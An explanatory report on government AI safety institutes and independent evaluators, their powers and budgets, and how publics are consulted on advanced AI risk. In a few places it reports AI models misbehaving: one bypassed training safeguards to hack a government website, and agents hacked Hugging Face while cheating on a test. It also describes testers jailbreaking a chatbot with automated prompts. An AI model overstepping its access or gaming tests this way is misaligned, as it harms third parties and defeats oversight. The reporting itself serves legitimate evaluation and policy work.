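# Government AI safety institutes and independent research bodies in public consultation on advanced AI risk

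## Who judges the risks of advanced AI, and what consulting people means

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 the UK, the US and other governments have set up technical institutes to test them, while universities, charities and specialist groups study them from outside government. Before a government acts on the testers' findings, it may ask other people for views or evidence. Any organised way of doing this counts as consultation.

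A decision about advanced AI, such as whether a company may release a new model, requires estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and judging how much of that risk is acceptable in return for what the model offers. Skill at estimating risk gives a person no special standing to decide what is acceptable, so a consultation that doesn't separate the two questions will tend to ask the wrong people.

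On 30 November 2026, the UK's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI. Byrne (2026), the MP who had questioned him, printed the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI's staff believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This is an estimate that new evidence could raise or lower. Burnham then said that humans have to remain in control of the technology, which is a view about what a society should refuse to accept. US President Donald Trump has taken a different view, although the US also has an institute. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI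 tipping point* (2026).

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

The distinction between risk assessment and risk management is older than AI. Its classic statement is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which concerned toxic chemicals. The report defines risk assessment as the use of facts to establish how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Assessors take up to four steps. They find out whether a substance causes harm, how the harm grows with the dose, and how much of it people are exposed to, then describe the resulting risk and its uncertainty. In a rough AI version, they would find out whether a model can help someone break into a network, how much more damage attackers do as models improve, and how many attackers get hold of one, then describe the overall risk. The report defines risk management as weighing policy options, considering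 the finished assessment alongside engineering, economic, social and political concerns.

Current risk standards make the same distinction under other names. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows them in separating risk analysis, which establishes likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, which compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk. Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a society or institution is prepared to accept for a given benefit. Aviation and nuclear regulators state their risk tolerance in figures, but most AI developers do not.

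Estimating a risk is mainly technical because evidence can, in principle, settle disputes about it. If two engineers disagree over whether a model can find flaws in banking software, they can test it on the software. Accepting a risk is mainly a matter of values because two people can agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether to accept the risk. One may expect to gain from the technology and the other to lose a job, or one may object to any danger that falls on people who had no say in it.

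LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes remarks that two Anthropic researchers made in September 2026. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, calling the race to self-improving AI "gambling with our lives". Neither doubted the danger, but they differed over whether a company that takes it seriously is acting responsibly if it keeps building AI.

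Before experts estimate a risk, though, they have to choose what to count, and that choice favours some people's concerns over others'. The National Academies' 1996 study *Understanding Risk* gives an example from American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths fell steeply per million tons of coal but rose slightly per thousand miners. Both figures are correct. A government that needs a certain amount of coal will look at deaths per ton, while a union leader will look at deaths per miner. Even a simple count of deaths involves a value judgement, because it gives the death of a child the same weight as the death of a ninety-year-old, whereas a count of lost years of life does not.

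According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months in its earlier research and in under five months by February 2026. Burnham told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Measuring task length can reveal a danger before it harms anyone, but it doesn't account for who the attackers are or how good the defences are. Attack reports cover real attacks, but only those that victims noticed and reported. Ziosi and colleagues raise a similar worry about capability thresholds, the levels of performance at which a developer promises extra safeguards. These thresholds are proxies for risk, not measures of it, and they suit some harms badly, such as damage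 to fundamental rights, which testing a model's performance alone will not reveal.

The scope of a risk study matters as much as the measure it uses. Chester, a mostly low-income and African American city in Pennsylvania, already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several toxic waste sites when a company proposed a soil decontamination plant there. The state's environmental agency offered to estimate the extra risk from the new plant. Residents' representatives replied that the city already had more than its share of the burden, and the regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study all of Chester's pollution together. Either study would be respectable science, but choosing between them means deciding whether the existing burden counts.

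Developers of advanced AI face the same choice and often choose as the state agency does. Many report marginal risk, which is how much a new model changes the risk relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. If every company compares its next release with its last one, the total risk can grow even though each increase looks small.

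Outsiders can also know facts that experts don't. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British scientists told sheep farmers in Cumbria that their lambs would stay contaminated for a few weeks. They had assumed that radioactive caesium would soon become fixed in the soil, as it does in the clays of southern England. In Cumbria's acidic, organic soils, the grass kept absorbing the caesium, and the problem lasted far longer. Officials also advised the farmers to keep their lambs out of the valleys, which nobody could do with flocks on unfenced land. Consulting the farmers would have improved the estimate, whether or not they had a right to a say.

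So the division is useful for sorting questions, but not for assigning them to two separate groups of people. The National Research Council committee wanted regulators to keep the two judgements distinct and to record the policy choices within each assessment. But it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, partly because assessors there would respond more slowly to what regulators needed to know. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had already urged decision-makers to acknowledge their value judgements openly. The 1996 study went furthest, as its committee wanted affected people in the discussion from the moment someone frames the problem. It coined the term "analytic-deliberative process" for this combination of analysis and discussion.

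### The harms and the bodies that judge them

Advanced AI could cause several kinds of harm. People may misuse it to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Operators may lose control of a system that deceives them or resists correction. It may also disrupt society on a large scale through unemployment, manipulation or damage to democratic institutions.

Some of these harms have left far more evidence than others. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The same article mentions an OpenAI model that bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Estimators can count incidents like these, but a permanent loss of control has no precedent,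 so estimates of it rely more on judgement and leave more room for the estimator's own outlook.

Four kinds of actor judge the risks of advanced AI. Governments pass laws and answer to voters for the limits they set. Burnham argued in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that elected governments must shape AI's future. Developers build the systems and know the most about them. An AI safety institute is a technical government body that tests and studies advanced AI. An independent research body studies or evaluates AI risk from outside both the government and the developers.

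AISI, which the UK government founded around the Bletchley summit of 2023, estimates the risks of AI models but lacks a regulator's legal power to require, restrict or forbid something. The UK's nuclear regulator, for example, can refuse a power station its licence. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and will not designate any system as "safe". Britain placed its assessors outside the regulatory agencies, which is roughly what the 1983 committee had advised against. But that committee was thinking of agencies that already both assessed and regulated risks, while in 2023, by the government's account, most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them.

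Where no regulator has power over a release, the developer both estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' safety policies partly on whether the company had consulted the public, or sought guidance from regulators, about how much risk to tolerate. One developer scored 0% on this criterion, with no evidence that it had done either. Ziosi and colleagues say that affected members of the public should help define acceptable risk, alongside developers, standards bodies and researchers.

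### Four ways of asking

The methods of consultation differ in what they demand of people and in what comes back.

| Method | What it asks of people | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Polling | A few minutes' answers to fixed questions, from a sample that mirrors the population | The share of the population that holds each opinion at that date |
| Open call for comment | Written views or evidence, from anyone who chooses to respond to a published proposal | Arguments, facts and objections from people with a reason to write |
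| Deliberation | Hours or days of learning and discussion before judging, often from a small group that reflects the population | Reasoned recommendations, often with conditions |
| Expert elicitation | Specialists' estimates of uncertain quantities, under a structured procedure | A combined estimate or a range, and a record of how far the experts disagree |

*What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) reviews research that shows how polling and deliberation complement each other. In one British survey, nine in ten people thought AI beneficial for detecting the risk of cancer. A juror on the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a deliberative panel, found biometric identification uncontroversial for getting money out of a bank but a different matter when the police use it to watch a street. Policymakers can apply the survey's proportion to the whole country. They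 cannot learn from the juror's remark how many people agree, but they could base a rule on the distinction it draws. Surveys are the more common kind of evidence. The review drew on 14 surveys and nine deliberative processes, and Field Reid and colleagues suggested that the gap may point to a need for deeper engagement.

Expert elicitation is suited to estimating risks. A panel of virologists can put a range on the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen, but if a ministry asks the same panel what chance is tolerable, it learns the values of a small and unusual group. Polling the public on the probability of a catastrophe is the reverse mistake. The answers show how worried people are, which a government may need to know, but very little about the probability. An open call can help with both estimating a risk and deciding whether it is tolerable, since a respondent may send in a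 missing fact or a moral objection. However, the number of responses on each side can't be used to infer what the population thinks, because the respondents selected themselves.

### From the question to the decision

The National Academies committee concluded in 1996 that any description of a risk should start from the decision it has to inform. Consultation should start there too. Suppose a government is considering whether to require developers to submit new models for testing before release.

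1. The commissioning body orders the consultation and ought to act on the results. Here it is the ministry that would draft the law.
2. The question limits what anyone can answer. "Should testing be compulsory?" invites a yes or a no, while "What should a developer have to show before release?" invites conditions. American analysts in the 1970s compared coal with nuclear power as ways to meet the country's demand for electricity and never considered slowing the growth of that demand. However good the comparison was, it could not recommend an option that the question had left out.
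3. The convenor runs the process. The ministry could do this itself, or hand the work to an institute, a university or a charity.
4. The evidence is whatever participants read and hear. Whoever selects it decides, for example, whether they see a model's marginal risk or the total.
5. The participants may be specialists, organisations or members of the public. Field Reid and colleagues use "the public" for citizens and residents, as distinct from companies, policy professionals and civil society organisations, and stress that it contains many groups with unequal power.
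6. The output takes the form that the method allows: a percentage, a summary of comments, a set of recommendations or a range of probabilities.
7. The decision returns to the commissioning body, which may adopt the output, change it or reject it, with or without giving reasons.

A consultation can complete the first six of these steps well and still have no effect if the seventh fails. Field Reid and colleagues noted some hesitation about whether governments are able or willing to take the results of public participation seriously, and warned that a tick-box exercise puts the decision's legitimacy at risk.

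## What government AI safety institutes may do, and what they depend on

An AI safety institute could supply the evidence for a public consultation or run the consultation itself. How well it could do either depends on its mandate, whether developers let it test their models, and whether it can publish what it finds. In 2026 the British institute temporarily lost early access to some American models, and the American institute stopped publishing its assessments.

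### The first institutes

Britain and the US announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. It explains this focus by arguing that existing agencies can deal with AI's effects on their own sectors, but the most advanced models change so fast that governments need a dedicated body to keep up with them.

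The institutes' main work was the safety evaluation. Staff set a model a series of tasks to find out how it behaves and what it can do, such as helping someone to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Araujo and colleagues sorted the work around these tests into three functions:

- Research, which included designing better evaluations and studying how to make AI systems safe.
- Standards, meaning guidelines and protocols for industry and government. In the US and Japan these were light-touch.
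- Cooperation, which meant connecting government, industry and society, and working with other countries.

Consulting the public is not a core function in this account, although an institute could do it as part of cooperation.

Araujo and colleagues also recorded criticisms of the institutes. Some critics thought that the institutes specialised too much and might neglect fairness and bias, and others that they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. Critics also said that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. That problem is hard to avoid, because an institute that cannot demand access to an AI system has to stay on good terms with the company that owns it.

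### What the UK promised the public

In AISI's founding paper, the UK government said the institute would share its findings, where appropriate, with the public, policymakers, regulators, companies and other countries. It planned voluntary channels for exchanging information with civil society and "the broader public". It also wanted partnerships with civil society organisations, and said that they and academics were too often left out of the development of advanced AI.

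A few of the paper's ideas would have let the public give input as well as receive information. The institute might support a process for people to report harms caused by AI systems already in use. It might also build platforms that let many people contribute to risk assessment or to the training of models. The government offered these as examples of what the institute could do and did not commit to any of them.

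The paper contains no duty to consult the public. AISI has no founding statute that could impose one either, because ministers set it up without legislation (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Araujo and colleagues' definition of the model doesn't require institutes to consult the public. Rost also found that the UK still had no effective system for reporting AI incidents in early 2026.

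### AISI's resources and publications

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In June 2026 its website listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to the government's supercomputers and over £15 million for research grants. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, many of the staff took a pay cut to join from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

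*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Indian Express, describes how four AISI experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The testers pass such results to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. By May 2026, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

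The institute also publishes results for a wider audience. In December 2025 it released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main findings. Models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Safeguards also improved. The time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, though they still found a way around the safeguards of every system.

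The department said that the report should improve public understanding and was not meant to recommend policy. That makes it useful in a consultation, since participants can read the figures without the testers telling them what to conclude. But they would see only what AISI can release. According to the Bloomberg column, the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and some talk privately about their worries over new systems.

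On 30 November 2026, the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's (2026) *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the same day Burnham read from it in Parliament. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes more of it. AISI's two directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. These are still estimates of risk, but they are blunter than anything the department highlighted a year earlier.

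### From "safety" to "security"

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which was a large change by the founding paper's definitions. The paper defined AI safety as understanding and preventing many types of harm, including psychological, social and economic harm, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might damage them or steal from them. The institute's first evaluation plans had included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy.

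Rost says the government excluded bias, discrimination and broader societal harms from the institute's scope, and that this raises the question of whose concerns the institute serves. He regards the change as political, with no technical reason behind it.

The institute's website is consistent with Rost's criticism about bias and discrimination, since neither appeared among the research areas it gave as examples in June 2026. But he goes too far about societal harms in general. The website listed research on how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, and on how society could become more resilient as AI spreads. It also listed work on whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, which has little to do with security in the 2023 sense. AISI's work is broader than its new name suggests, but a consultation on unfair treatment by AI, for example in hiring, would have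 to get much of its evidence from other sources.

### The dispute over American models

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos, a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without having let AISI test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before.

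ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to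 withhold models from UK agency*.

The American reason is serious, because a model that is good at finding software flaws threatens anyone who hasn't yet fixed them. But the request meant AISI now needed a foreign government's consent as well as the developer's.

The White House soon reversed its position. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, while Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and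 technology executives together.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI regained access after 17 days. But that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and AISI had already gone without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks before the first report. The resolution was also partial. The Indian Express reported that Narayan didn't list all the models AISI was testing. The one he named, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, whereas the American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The reversal allowed developers to share their models but didn't oblige them to. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

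Before these events, Rost had identified a related weakness, which is that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to give AISI a model. In September, people found out from newspapers and de Zoete's letter. A citizens' panel that relied on AISI's tests might therefore not know which models were missing from them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it help set requirements for private firms that test AI, and that the UK's national accreditation service could then certify those firms. AISI could also build on Inspect, its free testing software, which several other countries' institutes already use. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate for this. Their plan would make AISI useful even if developers shared little with it. But it would not solve the problem of access to unreleased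 models, because the private firms would need the developers' permission too.

### The American institute in 2026

The US AI Safety Institute began in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and moved its focus from safety towards innovation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. By May 2026 CAISI was reviewing models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

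In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked there. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, and in early November the centre still had no permanent director.

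Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, reports that the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, without explanation, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June. The centre kept testing, so its work could still inform the government but not the public. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the assessments it had already published included those of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

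Even inside the government, CAISI seems to have had little influence. In June the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI had apparently tested the model only days earlier, but that the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, and did not name CAISI as a participant. In May, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if nothing follows from the review. CAISI fell short of that standard, regardless of the quality of its tests.

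In autumn 2026 the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (8 November 2026), officials there had been told to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, so the details of the arrangement are unclear.

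Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Others told the agency that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI's distance from the White House did not protect Burns's job or the centre's right to publish, and senior officials made the biggest decisions without paying the centre much attention. AISI is close to its head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and Transformer considers AISI more influential across government than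 CAISI.

However, AISI publishes much of what it finds. If CAISSI's findings go only to the White House, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone changed them first or whether the president took any notice. Being close to the White House might well make the centre more influential, but it would not help a public consultation unless the centre also published its findings.

Some members of Congress want to strengthen the centre by law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, proposed in July, would have written the centre's existing role into statute and raised its funding to $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million. A statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre, but money and legal status alone would not oblige developers to act on its results. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in May that large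 developers must pass a government review before they could win government contracts. That would give the reviewers some leverage over companies even if they could not block releases.

### Comparing the British and American budgets

Published comparisons of the two institutes' money differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | UK | US | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Araujo and colleagues, October 2024 | £100 million until 2030 | $10 million for 2024/25 | None given |
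| The Indian Express, May 2026 | £360 million of government backing (about $480 million) | About $10 million in 2026 | UK "larger and better funded" |
| Transformer, July 2026 | No figure given | About $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan | UK has almost six times as much |
| Mint, September 2026 | £240 million received in 2025, and about £66 million a year | $10 million a year | None given |
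| Associated Press, November 2026 | No figure given | $10 million a year | US has about one-eighth as much |

The ratios from Transformer and the Associated Press are compatible. At the exchange rate in the New York Times article, AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million. That is nearly nine times CAISI's regular $10 million, and nearly six times the $15 million that Transformer reaches by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The £240 million and £360 million are too large to be annual budgets, so comparing them with one year of American spending exaggerates the gap. The gap is still big, which one might not expect, since OpenAI and Anthropic are American.

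### The EU AI Office and other institutes

The EU created its AI Office in early 2024, while it was still completing the AI Act, its main law on AI. Araujo and colleagues treated the Office separately from the first wave because its mandate is much broader and stronger. It regulates the AI market across the EU. It also does much of what an institute does: it has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and takes part in international meetings of institutes. It started with €46.5 million in funding.

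The AI Act gives European authorities powers that AISI and CAISSI lack, such as withdrawing a system that breaks the rules. However, Rost notes that enforcement depends partly on national authorities, and that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both authorities the Act requires. For high-risk systems, the Act also relies heavily on providers to assess themselves, and the EU has deferred some key obligations. Rost rates the Act's provisions for correcting AI systems as "adequate" and AISI's as "failing", because AISI cannot require changes to a model or block its release. These are one analyst's ratings, and he says others might rate borderline cases differently.

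The EU also has a stronger democratic basis for its work. The European Parliament passed the AI Act after extensive public consultation on it, whereas a ministerial decision created AISI. But legal powers evidently don't guarantee that a body will listen well to the public. When the EU later drew up a code of practice for general-purpose models, critics said the process favoured industry over civil society.

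Less is known about the other institutes, and most of what follows dates from 2024. Japan's institute ran evaluations and developed standards, but its funding was unclear to outsiders. Canada had committed C$50 million to an institute that looked similar to those in the first wave, but had released few details. Singapore had turned the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research body it had given $37 million in 2022, into its institute. Australia had formed an institute by May 2026, according to the New York Times.

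Governments founded an international network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to coordinate testing across countries. It could help countries with no advanced AI developers, which could use a partner's results when they couldn't get a model themselves. Rost says the network has weakened, since the US withdrew from commitments to test jointly, and that its coordinating role is now increasingly nominal. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI still had an agreement to share research and testing, but it didn't stop the White House from making its request two months later.

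Britain is now trying to rebuild some of this cooperation. Burnham wants an international agreement on AI at the G20 summit the UK will host in November 2027. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards for other countries to discuss, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

### The case for a separate regulator

In November 2026 a House of Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made its case for changing the British system in a report called *Guardrails for Growth*. SCL, a British society for technology law, has summarised it. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The MPs found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. They listed ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards, among them:

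- no definition of unacceptable harms or of risk thresholds
- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses
- no power to halt unsafe development or deployment

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. AISI would give ministers technical evidence. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament, and the regulator would enforce the limits they set.

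The Bloomberg columnist would rather give AISI "more teeth" and asks what the point is of monitoring a dangerous technology if you can't stop anyone from building it. Having one body both monitor the technology and decide whether to stop it would shorten the time between a bad test result and action. It would also avoid the slow response to regulators' needs that the National Research Council feared in 1983.

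On the other hand, AISI's testers find flaws and help developers fix them, and a company may be less open with testers who could ban its product. Staff at an institute with enforcement powers might also feel pressure to make their findings fit its decisions. The committee's design protects AISI from both problems, provided that the regulator can get the evidence it needs quickly.

Britain would still depend on the US even if it had legal powers to require testing. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, which would end the reliance on developers' goodwill. But if such a law had been in force in September, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced contradictory demands from two governments and might have delayed their British releases.

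The committee says that firms, Parliament and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence and with what right of challenge. But knowing who sets a limit doesn't give them a say in it. Ministers who must decide what society will accept still need a way to find out what that is, and they can't learn it from AISI's tests.

The table compares the three bodies about which most is known.

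| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test advanced AI, research its risks and inform government | Test AI models and develop standards | Regulate AI in the EU and evaluate general-purpose models |
| Powers | Cannot demand a model or block its release | Cannot oblige developers or other agencies to follow its advice | Legal powers under the AI Act, with enforcement partly in national hands |
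| Budget | £66 million a year (June 2026) | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | €46.5 million to set up (2024 figure) |
| Access to models | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 and at least partly restored in October | Voluntary agreements with five developers (May 2026) | Legal duties on providers, with much self-assessment for high-risk systems |
| Publication | Trends Report, test results and free testing software | No model assessments since June 2026 (as of November) | Codes of practice |
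| Public role | Informs the public; its founding paper sets no duty to consult | Informed the public through its assessments until June 2026 | Outside groups contributed to the code of practice, though critics say industry had better access |

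## Independent research bodies and what their independence rests on

AISI is part of a government department, and officials at its American counterpart have reportedly begun answering to the White House. People who distrust those governments may prefer evidence from an independent research body. Such a body still needs funding, and if it tests unreleased models it needs the developers' permission, just as AISI does, so it can still depend on the companies it studies.

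### What the bodies do

Policy and public-attitudes institutes study how governments and companies should handle AI and what people think of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, published Field Reid and colleagues' review of public attitudes. The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does policy research and trains people to work in the field.

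These institutes can help connect a model's test results with actual harm. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises a study in which Luca Righetti supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the study gave similar estimates but were very uncertain about them.

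Technical evaluators test the models themselves. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is secretly working against its developer's intentions. Evaluators also investigate accidents. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research documented an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

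Even a completely independent evaluator can be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether test results hold outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that the tests are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

Specialists in public participation, such as Connected by Data, the Collective Intelligence Project and Involve, find ways for members of the public to learn about a question and discuss it. They are skilled at recruiting participants, framing questions and running discussions, but they don't test models.

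The three kinds of body often work together. The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes belonged to the consortium behind Public Voices in AI, a 2024–2025 project that also worked with a panel convened by Connected by Data. The consortium surveyed over 3,500 members of the public and over 4,000 AI researchers, and reviewed more than 300 earlier studies, according to the project's *How to build the AI-enabled society*.

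### Five things to check

Calling a body "independent" says little until one knows who could influence it, and how. Five questions cover most of the ways:

1. Money: who pays, and could the body carry on if its largest funder left?
2. Appointments: who chooses its leaders, and who can remove them?
3. Access to systems: whose permission does it need to study a model, and can they withdraw it?
4. Choice of questions: who decides what it studies, and what counts as a bad result?
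5. Freedom to publish: can anyone block, delay or edit its findings?

Donations fund METR. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it had not accepted payment from the leading developers for running evaluations. METR also cannot take donations from those companies' employees or at their direction. That rule doesn't mention investors or former employees, who may also profit from a developer's success, though METR has a separate policy on conflicts of interest. METR discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supported it in kind with access to models and with tokens, the units in which companies meter AI use.

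METR says in *Why donate?* that independent funding has been crucial for pursuing the most promising research. The organisation's work includes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity. A company that sells such tools would have had little reason to fund the trial.

Other bodies accept commissions from developers. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists its clients on its *Support us* page. It evaluated models for xAI in 2025, ran a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, and consulted for the UK's technology department. Because Epoch discloses the xAI contract, readers can look more closely at what it writes about xAI, though taking commissions doesn't make its findings wrong.

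Private donations also create dependence when they come from few people. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has funded GovAI, Epoch AI and Apollo Research. These organisations have separate staff and leaders, but all three could lose funding at once if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities. A convenor that invited one expert from each might also hear a narrower range of views than it would expect from three separate organisations.

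State funding can protect a body from commercial pressure. METR's donors include public institutions such as AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. RAi UK, a publicly funded research programme, funded Public Voices in AI, which passed some of the money to groups that few technology companies would think of sponsoring, such as the Migrants' Rights Network and The Workers' Observatory. The Public Voices in AI team still criticised the government, complaining that important processes, such as the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, excluded the country's experts on public involvement.

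The Alan Turing Institute, which relies heavily on public funding, has fared worse. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to its chair that defence and national security should be at the core of its work, that its leadership should reflect this, and that the government might review its long-term funding. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure that September.

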